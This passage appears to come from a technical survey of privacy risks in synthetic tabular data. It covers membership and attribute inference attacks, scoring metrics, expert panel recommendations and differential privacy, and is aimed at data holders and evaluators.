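2. Take records that were in each shadow dataset and others that were not, and measure the model's loss on both kinds for given starting noise.
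3. Train a small neural network to tell members from outsiders by these measurements.
4. Apply the network to any record and the data holder's model.

The attack has a white-box and a black-box version. The Vector Institute's white paper *Privacy Potions for Production*, written with Accenture, EY, Hitachi Rail and Unilever, builds on the competition. It examines how the success of such attacks changes with the model's configuration and the attacker's knowledge.

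### Is the attacker realistic?

In every attack described here, the attacker already knows the target's record. The other requirements differ:

| Attack | Access to the generator | Side data | Generators the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended TAPAS | Released table and knowledge of the training method | Auxiliary records from the same population | 1,000 per target |
| DOMIAS, Gen-LRA | Released table only | Reference records from the same population | None |
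| MIDST, black-box | Generated data | Auxiliary records | About 20 in total |
| MIDST, white-box | All internal parameters | Auxiliary records | About 20 in total |

Ward and colleagues consider shadow-model attacks unrealistic for a released table, since the data holder can defeat them by not saying which generator produced it. Pilgram and colleagues also regard white-box access and large auxiliary datasets as unreasonable assumptions. However, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) points out that attackers can find auxiliary data in public records, on social media or in earlier data breaches.

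Keeping the generator secret is a fragile defence for a public table, because the data holder cannot recall the table if someone reveals the method years later. Evaluators already know the method, so they have good reason to test the stronger attack that uses it, even if few outsiders could carry it out today.

### Scoring the guesses

Most attacks give each target a score and guess that it was in the training data if the score is above some cut-off. The AUC summarises an attack's performance across all cut-offs as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half.

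An average measure such as AUC can hide serious leaks. If an attack identifies 50 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. This is barely better than chance, although 50 people are fully exposed.

Many researchers therefore report the true positive rate, the share of members the attack identifies, at a low false positive rate, the share of outsiders it mislabels as members. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, random guessing would identify 1 per cent of members, while the attack just described identifies about 6 per cent. Lautraite and colleagues allow 10 per cent of outsiders to be mislabelled, while Yao and colleagues allowed none when they tested diffusion models. However, Yao and colleagues used only 200 outsiders per model, so even an attack that mislabelled none of them could have an actual false positive rate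 of up to about 1.5 per cent.

Neither rate shows how often an accusation is correct. That is the attack's precision, which also depends on how many of the targets are members. If p is that share,

precision = (TPR × p) ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies one invented attack, with a TPR of 20 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent, to four groups of 10,000 targets.

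| Members among the targets | Members found | Outsiders accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 180 | 53% |
| 100 (1%) | 20 | 198 | 9% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2 | 200 | 1% |

The attack performs equally well in all four rows, but as members become rarer, its positive results go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. If a leak never produces false positives, however, the attacker can trust every positive result, no matter how rare members are.

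Pilgram and colleagues found that most published metrics use a set of targets, half of which are members of the training data. If the attacker chooses targets from the same population as the training data, the share of members should be the size of the training data divided by the size of that population.

### F1 and the uncertain threshold

The F1 score, common in health research, also depends on the share of members, p. An attacker who ignores the synthetic data and calls everyone a member scores

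F_naive = 2p ÷ (1 + p),

or 0.67 when half the targets are members. Recommendation R6 of the expert panel is therefore to report F1 relative to guessing:

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) ÷ (1 − F_naive).

Pilgram and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains nearly everyone in its population. Guessing alone then scores an F1 of 0.95, so an attack that scores 0.9505 has an F_rel of only 0.01, and the release adds almost nothing to what an attacker could do without it. If the training set contains 0.5 per cent of the population, guessing scores 0.01. An attack with an F1 of 0.3 then has an F_rel of 0.29, which means the release helps the attacker a good deal.

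Relative F1 also has a weakness, because it can be 0 even when an attack exposes some people with certainty. Suppose a tenth of the targets are members, and an attack identifies a tenth of those members with no false alarms. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. Calling everyone a member gives a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so F1 is also 0.18, and F_rel is therefore 0. Pilgram and colleagues suggest giving more weight to precision where false alarms matter more to the attacker. With F0.5, which does this, the same attack has a relative score of 0.27.

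That shift matters for R7, which proposed a relative F1 of 0.2 as a starting point for deciding what is acceptable, mainly because several earlier studies had used this value. R7 was the only statement on which the panel settled on uncertainty. Some members thought any default was inadequate because data holders might rely on it without considering how sensitive their data are. Others thought there was too little evidence for 0.2. These doubts seem justified, since the choice of weights alone can move an attack's relative F1 from 0 to well above the threshold.

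### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent results depend heavily on the combination of generator and data. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* describes a cheap test that a data holder can run without training any shadow models. It measures the distance from real records to their nearest synthetic neighbours, separately for known members and outsiders, and fits a smooth curve to each set of distances. For a new record at distance d, the probability of membership is

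P(member | d) = f_member(d) ÷ (f_member(d) + f_outsider(d)),

where the two f's are the heights of the curves. Half the targets were members, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows the actual percentages.

| Data | CTGAN | ADS-GAN | DPGAN | TabDDPM | TVAE | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (hospital) | 75.6 | 73.7 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
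| UK census | 50.1 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| Texas-100X (hospital) | 84.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 97.5 |
| Nexoid (Covid-19) | 50.8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 58.5 |

The diffusion model TabDDPM leaked badly on one hospital dataset and hardly at all, by this test, on the other, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a generator is safe on another. The Bayesian network was the most vulnerable generator overall. DPGAN, which uses differential privacy, was the least vulnerable, but the attacker still scored 71 per cent against it on the Texas data.

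The UK census results also show a problem with F1. The attack's scores against TabDDPM (0.633) and the Bayesian network (0.631) are almost identical, and both are slightly lower than the score from labelling everyone a member. Yet the attack is useless against TabDDPM and right 63 per cent of the time against the Bayesian network.

Lautraite and colleagues attacked SMOTE, Avatar and Simulant, which combine a patient's record with those of similar patients. Different attacks tend to identify different members, so they combined several, using 50 shadow models to learn how much weight to give each one in different parts of the data. The combined attack consistently outperformed any single attack, and all three methods were highly vulnerable. The attacker had only the synthetic table, but knew the method and its settings.

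Not every study finds a leak. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* concludes that these models, which produce sequences of measurements such as a patient's vital signs, preserve privacy. This finding can hold for the models and attacks tested without extending to models that generate ordinary tables.

Genomic data pose special difficulties because relatives share much of their DNA, so a synthetic genome may resemble someone because a sibling was in the training data. *PRISM-G*, a privacy score for synthetic genomes, therefore combines three kinds of evidence: unusual closeness to real genomes, repetition of family or population patterns beyond what chance would explain, and exposure through rare variants and simple membership signals. *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (2026) proposes a weighted-distance attack on gene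 activity data that requires no access to the generator.

*Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) develops an attack tailored to synthetic genomes, on the grounds that standard attacks may be unsuitable for them. The attacks targeted language models that generate profiles of genetic variants. Training with differential privacy made the attacks less successful. Smaller models leaked less on average and were not significantly less useful.

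Canadian researchers have begun similar tests with CanPath, the country's largest population health study. *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (Marra, 2026) presents Reem Al-Saidi's study of synthetic genomic data as evidence that privacy has to be proven. *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026) introduces a test of data from the HAPNEST generator on the same cohort.

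### Which records to attack

Researchers disagree about whether to test the most exposed people or everyone. Meeus and colleagues developed a score that picks out records far from their nearest neighbours, so that evaluators can use their computing time where a leak is most likely. The argument for testing the most exposed people is that privacy law and ethics also protect the few whose high risk an average conceals.

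By contrast, Pilgram and colleagues recommend (R3) that evaluators calculate disclosure for all records rather than for a preselected "vulnerable" subset. They argue that nobody can know in advance which records are most exposed. A rare record isn't necessarily the easiest to attack, and a sensitive diagnosis makes disclosure more harmful but not more likely. They even advise against using metrics that require too much computation to run on every record.

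Isolation is clearly a useful clue to which records are vulnerable, but it may miss some of them. Scassola and colleagues found leaks about twice as often when they attacked the most isolated record as when they attacked a typical one. However, when Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records behind one Bayesian network, 200 were noticeably exposed, more than their usual selection of 100 could have included. Ward and colleagues also cite earlier work in which TabDDPM heavily copied people from certain demographic groups, whose records need not be isolated.

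A preselected sample can therefore show that a generator leaks, but not that it is safe. R3 is correct on the second point, but applying it strictly would rule out the strongest attacks because they require so much computation. A reasonable compromise is to run a fast attack on every record, then a more computationally intensive one on the most suspicious records and on some chosen at random.

Chance also affects the result. In the hospital example, an evaluator who examined only one synthetic table would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no 93-year-old and missing the leak. Recommendation R2 is therefore to report results from several tables as well as individual ones. Pilgram and colleagues suggest ten, the number at which measures of usefulness level off. If a data holder is about to publish one particular table, that table's result may matter most.

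### What the attacker learns

Researchers often justify membership tests with an example about HIV. An attacker knows Bob's medical history up to some point, but not that he has since tested positive. A clinic then publishes synthetic data from a model trained on its HIV patients' records. If the attacker can tell that Bob's record was in the training data, the attacker learns his diagnosis.

Pilgram and colleagues point out that the usual tests do not measure this danger. The evaluator splits the clinic's records into training and holdout data and asks the attacker to tell them apart. Everyone in both groups has HIV, so the attacker in the test already knows the diagnosis. All 21 membership metrics they reviewed drew their targets from the same population as the training data, 20 implicitly and one explicitly.

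They illustrated the difference with a simulation based on Ottawa, with 322,835 residents aged 20 to 39, of whom 2,172 have HIV. They trained a generator on 1,000 of those with HIV. The attacker received 1,000 targets and guessed that a target was in the training data whenever the target's age and sex matched a synthetic record. Of those guesses, 46 per cent were correct when the targets were young people with HIV, but only 0.3 per cent were correct when the targets were young residents in general, as in the story about Bob.

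These percentages are the shares of members among the targets (1,000 out of 2,172 and 1,000 out of 322,835). Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge that matching worked no better than guessing. The simulation shows how strongly the choice of targets affects precision, but it doesn't measure how well a capable attack would do on the general population. If an HIV patient has a unique combination of characteristics that the generator reproduces, an attacker could identify that patient with confidence even among 322,835 people.

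Recommendation R5 is to evaluate membership disclosure only when the attacker would learn something new about targets from the same population as the training data. A vaccine trial open to all residents of a city meets this condition, because an opponent of vaccination who discovers that a neighbour took part learns something about the neighbour's views, not just that they live in the city. Membership might also show that someone already known to have HIV took a particular drug.

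Lautraite and colleagues, by contrast, treat membership as serious because their AIDS and breast tumour datasets contain only people with those conditions. But the non-members in their test came from the same datasets, so these people had the conditions too. The results show that the methods leak, but not how reliably someone could discover a stranger's HIV infection. R5 is not a reason to dismiss that danger, but evaluators need a different test to measure it, with targets from the general population and a realistic share of members.

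### Cost and failed attacks

Ward and colleagues estimate that testing N targets with S shadow models for each condition requires training (N + 1) × S generators. With 100 targets and 1,000 models, that means training 101,000 generators, compared with fitting 101 much simpler density estimates for Gen-LRA. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* reports that its distance test was on average about 200,000 times faster than shadow-model attacks. Attacks that need less computation let evaluators test more records and tables, but they may miss leaks that a trained classifier would find.

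Evaluators may also test a slightly different generator from the one in use. They commonly attack a generator trained without the holdout data, but Pilgram and colleagues note that the data holder then trains the final generator on all the records. The attacks also measure how likely disclosure is if someone attempts it, without accounting for how likely an attempt is.

A low success rate may mean that the generator protects people well or that the attack is weak. Combined attacks get better results, which shows that a single attack can miss members. If an evaluator attacks 100 randomly chosen records and exposes none, up to about 3 per cent of all records could still be vulnerable to the same attack, or 3,000 people in a file of 100,000. A mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy can limit attacks that nobody has invented yet, and evaluators use membership attacks to check whether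 software provides the guarantee its developers claim.

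## Attribute inference and reconstruction

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the synthetic data to guess the rest. A neighbour who knows a man's age and smoking habits might use it to guess whether he has lung disease. Researchers often call this reconstruction when the attacker fills in several columns or recovers hidden values for many people at once. These attacks are closer than membership inference to what people usually fear from a data release, because the attacker does not need the whole record beforehand. But their success is harder to interpret, because useful synthetic data help anyone guess sensitive values, even for people who were never in the training data.

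### High accuracy without a leak

In an invented training set of 1,000 people, 160 of the 200 heavy smokers have chronic lung disease, as do 40 of the other 800 people. A good generator reproduces these proportions. An attacker who sees them in the synthetic table guesses that every heavy smoker has the disease and everyone else does not. The guess is right for 920 people (160 + 760), or 92 per cent.

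Now suppose the attacker makes the same guesses about another 1,000 people from the same region, whose records the data holder never used. If smoking and illness are equally common among them, the attacker is again right 92 per cent of the time, so people in the training data are no more exposed than people outside it. An attacker who guessed that everyone was healthy would be right 80 per cent of the time. The data holder could reduce the attacker's accuracy to that level only by hiding the link between smoking and lung disease.

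Measures that compare what an attacker knows before and after a release would count even this link as a privacy violation, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out.

A dispute over the 2020 US census concerned the same point. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. Their predictions were as accurate with census data under the new privacy protection as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the protection might not be universal. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the predictions reflect a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so a voter who moved across the country could get a different prediction. They wrote that calling this a breach "is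 to define science to be a privacy attack".

### Correct attribution probability

Several software packages measure attribute disclosure with the correct attribution probability, or CAP. Mark Elliot introduced it in 2014 under the name "empirical differential privacy", according to *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data* (2023). The evaluator chooses the columns that the attacker knows and one hidden column. For each real person,

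CAP = synthetic records with the person's known values and true hidden value ÷ synthetic records with the person's known values.

In the smoking example, a heavy smoker who is ill has a CAP of 0.8, and one who is healthy has a CAP of 0.2. The average CAP is 0.68 for heavy smokers, 0.905 for everyone else and 0.86 overall.

An average of 0.86 means little without a baseline, and evaluators use different ones. *Privacy risk from synthetic data* (2024) describes scaling the score so that 0 corresponds to an attacker who knows only how common each hidden value is. The R package *riskutility* instead subtracts the share of people who have the commonest value. It calls the result "differential CAP", a name that other researchers use for the plain average. The same smoking data therefore produce very different scores:

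| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average CAP | 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.905 | 0.86 |
| Scaled against a random draw from the overall rates | (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) | 0.56 |
| Minus the share of the commonest value | 0.86 − 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Attack accuracy inside minus outside the training data | 0.92 − 0.92 | 0 |

Only the last row shows that nobody lost privacy by being in the training data. In the two rows above it, the link between smoking and disease still counts as a risk.

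*Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) uses a different baseline, taken from the original records. It compares the attacker's success with the chance of guessing right by drawing at random from the real people who share the values the attacker already knows. This measures the risk that the synthetic table adds to what the original already contained. By that description, an exact copy of the training data would add no risk.

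Averages can also hide who is at risk. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) reports an average CAP of 0.749 for synthetic versions of a youth survey and 0.753 for the confidential original. Yet most marijuana users had a low CAP in both. The high average came mainly from correct guesses that someone did not use marijuana.

Stricter versions count only people for whom all the matching synthetic records agree on the hidden value, much as in a homogeneity attack. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, apply one to a Polish survey of 5,000 people. The attacker knows each person's sex, age, region and size of town, and looks for a depression score:

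1. For 64.9 per cent of the real people, at least one synthetic record has the same known values.
2. For 34.2 per cent, all the matching synthetic records also agree on the depression score.
3. For 9.5 per cent, that score is correct.

The last figure is called DiSCO (disclosive in synthetic, correct in original). Dividing it by the second figure gives targeted CAP (TCAP), which is 28 per cent. Raab and colleagues prefer DiSCO because it also reflects the protection people get when they have no match or when their matches disagree. DiSCO falls when the data holder releases fewer synthetic records, whereas TCAP hardly changes.

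Even unanimous and correct matches can come from common knowledge. When the hidden column recorded whether someone had worked abroad, DiSCO exceeded 50 per cent, but 95 per cent of these apparent disclosures were of the answer "no", which was true of 89 per cent of respondents. Similarly, 91 of the 92 people aged 19 were single. The software flags such cases so that the evaluator can exclude them. In the Adult census data, excluding "United States" as a native country cuts DiSCO for that column from 13.6 to 0.1 per cent. But the checks cover only one or two columns at a time, and someone still has to decide what counts as common knowledge.

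### Comparing members with non-members

Comparing people inside and outside the training data avoids most of these decisions. Recommendation R8 of the panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues is the rule that measures of attribute disclosure apply only to members and leave wider harm to a broader ethical framework. R9 endorses measuring attribute disclosure against a non-member baseline, for which the evaluator can use holdout data:

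member advantage = prediction accuracy for members − prediction accuracy for non-members.

A low accuracy can hide a large advantage over guessing. Suppose the hidden column records which of 50 equally common genetic variants a person has, and nobody can predict it from the other columns. Guessing is right 2 per cent of the time. If the generator copies 100 of its 1,000 training records and the attacker can find each copy through the known columns, the attacker gets the variant right for those 100 people and, by guessing, for about 18 of the other 900, an overall accuracy of about 12 per cent.

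| Invented release | Accuracy for members | Accuracy for non-members | Member advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, nothing copied | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Genetic variant, 100 records copied | 11.8% | 2% | 9.8 points |

By raw accuracy, the first release looks far more dangerous, although only the second exposes anyone in its training data.

*Data Reconstruction* (2024) turns this comparison into a formal definition called Narcissus resiliency. A system meets it if an attacker's output succeeds about as often against the real dataset as it would against a fresh dataset from the same population. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) gives the example of image collections that all contain the Mona Lisa. An attacker who produces the Mona Lisa has learned nothing about any particular collection. Narcissus resiliency can fail when someone combines releases, because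 two outputs may together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, measured the member advantage for a range of methods, using 1,000 Adult records and an attacker who knew everything about a person except whether their income was high or low. Their accuracy score gives more weight to the rarer answer, so an attacker who gives everyone the same answer scores 50.

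| Method | Members | Non-members | Member advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

Cell suppression and rank swapping edit real records. Cell suppression achieves k-anonymity by removing people with rare combinations of quasi-identifiers and publishing everyone else's record unchanged. But it has the largest member advantage in the table. On a set of health records, its output became more exposed as the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, because more records met the threshold for release. The output of the diffusion model TabDDPM became less exposed over the same range.

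Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal about the same amount about people outside the training data, but TabDDPM's member advantage is eight times as large. Golob and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for most other generators, and they conclude that most of the successful reconstruction reflects patterns in the population. That conclusion is about averages, though, and if a generator with Synthpop's scores also copied 10 of its 1,000 training records, the average score for members would rise by only about 0.3 points.

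In a larger test with 10,000 records, the attack against TabDDPM scored 3.4 times as high for the tenth of people with the most unusual quasi-identifiers as for everyone else, and seven times as high for American Indians and Alaska Natives as for white people. With cell suppression, the attack scored higher for white people than for American Indians and Alaska Natives, because the method had removed many of the records from the latter group.

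Some gap between members and non-members is normal, since models usually predict their own training data a little better than new data. Evaluators must therefore decide how large a gap to accept. Under R10, a member advantage above that threshold is unacceptable only if the accuracy for members also exceeds its own threshold. Pilgram and colleagues illustrate this with two attacks that infer a diagnosis. One has an AUC of 0.4 for members and 0.1 for non-members, and the other has 0.9 and 0.6. The member advantage is 0.3 in both cases, but the first attack does worse than chance even on members.

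R10 sensibly prevents alarm over guesses that remain poor, but evaluators who apply it to average accuracy can miss a serious leak. The attack on genetic variants is right only 11.8 per cent of the time, so it would fall below most thresholds. But an attacker who can recognise the copied rows learns the variants of 100 people with certainty. Evaluators should therefore also check the accuracy of the attacker's most confident guesses.

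### Solving for a hidden column

In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) separate individual leakage from population patterns without a holdout set. They pick a random person whose known values are unique in the data and replace that person's hidden yes-or-no value with a coin toss. Then they train the generator and release a synthetic table. Population patterns can't predict the coin toss, so an attacker without the synthetic table is right half the time.

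The attacker knows every column except the hidden one for everyone in the training data, but knows nothing about the generator. The attack treats the synthetic table as a source of statistics and solves for the hidden values that would produce them. A file of three patients shows the idea. Anna is 70, Ben is 50 and David is 72. The statistics show that

- one of the three patients has diabetes;
- one of the two men has it;
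- one of the two patients over 65 has it.

If only one patient has diabetes and that patient is a man, it is not Anna. If he is also over 65, it is not Ben. The patient must therefore be David, even though every group in the list also contains someone without diabetes.

Statistics from synthetic data are only approximate, so the equations usually contradict one another. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the hidden values t₁, …, tₙ, each between 0 and 1, that minimise the total error

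Σ |rⱼ − Qⱼ(t)|.

Here rⱼ is the value of statistic j according to the synthetic table, and Qⱼ(t) is its value if the hidden column were t. The attacker then rounds the target's value to 0 or 1.

Annamalai and colleagues use statistics that combine the hidden column with two known ones. They take a proportion from the synthetic table, such as the share of married, employed people who have a degree, and multiply it by the true number of married, employed people, which the attacker already knows. This made the attack up to 11.2 percentage points more accurate than taking the whole statistic from the synthetic table.

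They trained generators on 1,000 records at a time, either from a Californian census survey or from the San Francisco fire department's log of emergency calls. The attack worked best against RAP, which measures chosen statistics in the real data and produces a table to match them. These are the percentages of correct guesses:

| Synthetic records released | Census survey | Fire department |
|---|---|---|
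| 100 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4 | 94.8 |

The training data are the same size in every row, so an evaluator who tests a small table can badly underestimate the risk of releasing a large one. The attack did no better than chance against CTGAN, but CTGAN's statistics were also too inaccurate for most research. No generator without differential privacy kept both the average relative error below 20 per cent and the best attack's accuracy below 60 per cent.

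The highest figure, 94.8 per cent, does not concern personal data, because the fire records describe calls and the hidden value was the type of unit involved. The attack also assumes that the attacker already knows a lot. Annamalai and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that organisations sometimes publish the same data in several forms. The US Census Bureau, for instance, releases its income survey both as ordinary records and in a synthetic version with added tax data. The Annamalai attack also needs only a released table, whereas ReconSyn needs repeated access to exact similarity scores.

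Golob and colleagues later compared linear reconstruction with simpler attacks that train an ordinary prediction model on the synthetic data. The table shows their results for income in the Adult data with 1,000 records, averaged over all the methods they tested.

| Attack | Score for members | Member advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reconstruction | 63.3 | 4.0 |
| Random forest | 67.0 | 5.5 |
| Neural network | 70.1 | 2.5 |

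Linear reconstruction is therefore not always the strongest attack, though this comparison did not include RAP. The neural network has the highest score and the smallest member advantage, so more of its success comes from population patterns. The choice of attack also mattered much less than the choice of release method. In a broader test on several hidden columns, the same random forest scored between 16 and 52 depending on how the data holder produced the table.

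### Too many accurate statistics

Linear reconstruction builds on a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim about databases that answer questions about groups of people with some error in each answer. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives a short proof of the simplest form of this result. Suppose each of n people has a secret yes-or-no value. For every possible group, the database reports the number of members whose value is "yes", divided by n, with an error of at most α. An attacker can then recover the values of all but at most 4αn people.

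The attacker searches for any list of secrets that fits every published answer to within α. At least one exists, because the true list fits. For the group of people whose true value is "yes", the attacker's list and the true list are both within α of the published answer, so their counts of "yes" differ by at most 2αn. This difference is the number of people in the group whom the attacker wrongly marked "no". The same argument gives at most 2αn mistakes among people whose true value is "no", for a total of at most 4αn. With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 1 percentage point, the attacker is wrong about at most 40 of them.

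This version needs an answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups, which is feasible only for tiny files. Later versions need only about n suitable questions, provided the errors are much smaller than 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people. As Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, data holders must either allow far fewer questions than there are people or add so much noise that the database becomes almost useless.

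Anyone with a synthetic table can compute a large number of statistics by counting the rows with each combination of values. The Californian survey has 16 columns. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 105 pairs of known columns with four combinations each, giving 420 statistics about the hidden column from three-column combinations. Columns with more values would give many more. In the fire department data, increasing the number of statistics from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the accuracy of the attack on RAP by over 20 percentage points.

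The difference between a synthetic statistic and the real one acts as the noise. Part of it is sampling error, which shrinks as the synthetic table grows. If a generator has learned a proportion of 50 per cent exactly, a table of 1,000 rows will typically miss it by about 1.6 percentage points, and a table of one million rows by about 0.05. This is why the larger releases were much easier to attack. The rest of the noise comes from what the generator failed to learn, and CTGAN's large errors of this kind probably protected its training data.

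The theorem holds whatever the secrets are, so the attack works even when they follow no pattern in the population. It also rules out a synthetic table that is both safe and accurate for every analysis. Dwork and colleagues conclude that data holders have to choose which statistics matter most.

### Harm to people outside the training data

One objection to R8 is that an accurate guess can harm someone whether or not their record was in the training data. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that accurate inferences from other people's records can disclose private information. Golob and colleagues likewise argue that what an attacker learns about a person harms them in either case. People outside the training data also never had the chance to refuse to take part.

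A comparison with non-members can miss harm that depends on the members' own data. Suppose the training data include 30 people from a small ethnic community, 27 of whom have a hereditary disease. The synthetic data reveal the high rate, and an attacker uses it to predict the disease equally well for these 30 and for people from the community who did not take part, so the member advantage is zero. Removing any one of the 30 would barely change the rate, but if all 30 had stayed out, the attacker would have learned nothing about the community from this release.

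The best argument for R8 is that a privacy score should help a data holder improve the generator. A data holder can lower the member advantage by preventing the generator from copying, but can lower the accuracy for non-members only by hiding real patterns. No measure of leakage could determine whether to publish a finding that could stigmatise a community, because that depends on the finding's benefits, who will have access to it and what insurers and employers may legally do with it.

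Evaluators can still take this harm into account. They already calculate the accuracy for non-members as the baseline for R9, and that figure measures how much the release would help someone infer attributes of people in general. If they report it separately for small or stigmatised groups, an ethics committee can consider it alongside the member advantage.

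## Differential privacy as a limit on the generator

Differential privacy sets a maximum on how much a generator can leak, whereas an attack can only establish a minimum, because a better attack might find more. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the process that produces the data, and developers can prove that a generator meets it before it has processed anyone's record. In practice, the maximum is often too high to rule out much, and faulty software can leak more than it allows.

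### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. A process M that involves chance, such as training a generator, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Epsilon is the privacy budget. If it is 0, and δ is too, the output doesn't depend on anyone's record. If it is 1, the factor is 2.7, so a result that occurs 10 per cent of the time without Jane's record can occur at most 27 per cent of the time with it. Developers usually make δ tiny, for example one divided by the square of the number of people.

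The Bayesian network fitted to the invented hospital file fails this test. A generated table of 1,000 rows has a 63 per cent chance of containing a 93-year-old if the real patient's record is in the file, and no chance if it isn't. No finite ε can allow for this difference, because any multiple of zero is still zero. δ would have to be at least 0.63, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Differential privacy also ranks the three toy generators correctly. The random generator, which failed k-anonymity, has an epsilon of 0. The copying and signalling generators, which reached k = 5 and k = 6, have no finite epsilon for any δ below 1.

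Differential privacy limits the process that generates the data, whereas k describes a finished table. A differentially private generator may therefore produce an exact copy of somebody's record, but Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that the person can still plausibly deny having been in the training data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the generator would have been at least 37 per cent as likely to produce the same row if it had been trained without that person's record.

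### Post-processing and composition

Any computation on a differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the real data again. This property is called post-processing. The proof for a generator normally covers the trained model, including its internal parameters. Drawing records requires only those parameters, so customers can draw a million tables, or request as many records of 93-year-olds as they like, without weakening the guarantee. Ten tables may still reveal more than one, but the guarantee at the stated epsilon already holds against an attacker who has the whole model.

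Under composition, every new computation on the real data adds to the total epsilon. Two computations with epsilons of 1 and 2 have a combined epsilon of at most 3. Retraining or fine-tuning the generator on real records therefore uses more of the privacy budget, as does calculating a similarity score. This is why exact scores can leak information even when the generator is private.

### What epsilon allows an attacker

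Suppose δ is zero and an attacker considers it equally likely that Jane's record was or was not in the training data. Any output is at most e^ε times as probable in one case as in the other, so it can move the attacker's odds from 1:1 to e^ε:1 at most. The attacker's accuracy is therefore at most

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

If an attacker wrongly labels 1 per cent of non-members as members, they can correctly identify at most a share of members equal to the smaller of 0.01 × e^ε and 1 − 0.99 × e^(−ε). The odds in the last column of the table follow from the same argument when only one target in 1,000 is a member.

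| Epsilon | Highest accuracy at even odds | Most members found at 1% false positives | Highest certainty if 1 in 1,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.996% | 95.7% |

An epsilon of 1 is a meaningful limit. By the earlier link between membership and attribute inference, it also means that no attack can predict a sensitive value more than 46 percentage points better for members than for outsiders. An epsilon of 10 permits an almost perfect attack, although such an attack may not exist. These limits hold even for an attacker who has the trained model and knows every other training record, and few real attackers have nearly that much information.

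### Adding noise to counts

Many private generators for tables learn from marginals, which are counts of how often each combination of values occurs in a few columns. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, divide the work into three steps: select some marginals, measure them with added noise, and generate records that fit the noisy counts. In the hospital file, the marginal for age group and diuretics is

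| | Takes a diuretic | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 240 | 160 |
| 65 or under | 120 | 480 |

Each patient adds one to a single cell, however many cells there are, and random noise can hide a change that small. If the generator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cell, the counts might become 247, 151, 118 and 492. The share of over-65s on diuretics would then be 62 per cent instead of 60. This measurement has an epsilon of about 0.34 with δ at 0.00001. If a patient is equally likely to be in the data or not, the best possible membership attack is right 52 per cent of the time.

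When ages are listed in single years, the cell for 93-year-old men on diuretics contains one patient. After noise is added, the cell's count might be 12 or −7, and it might equally have been either if he had never been a patient. As with nationalities, the data holder must fix the list of ages beforehand.

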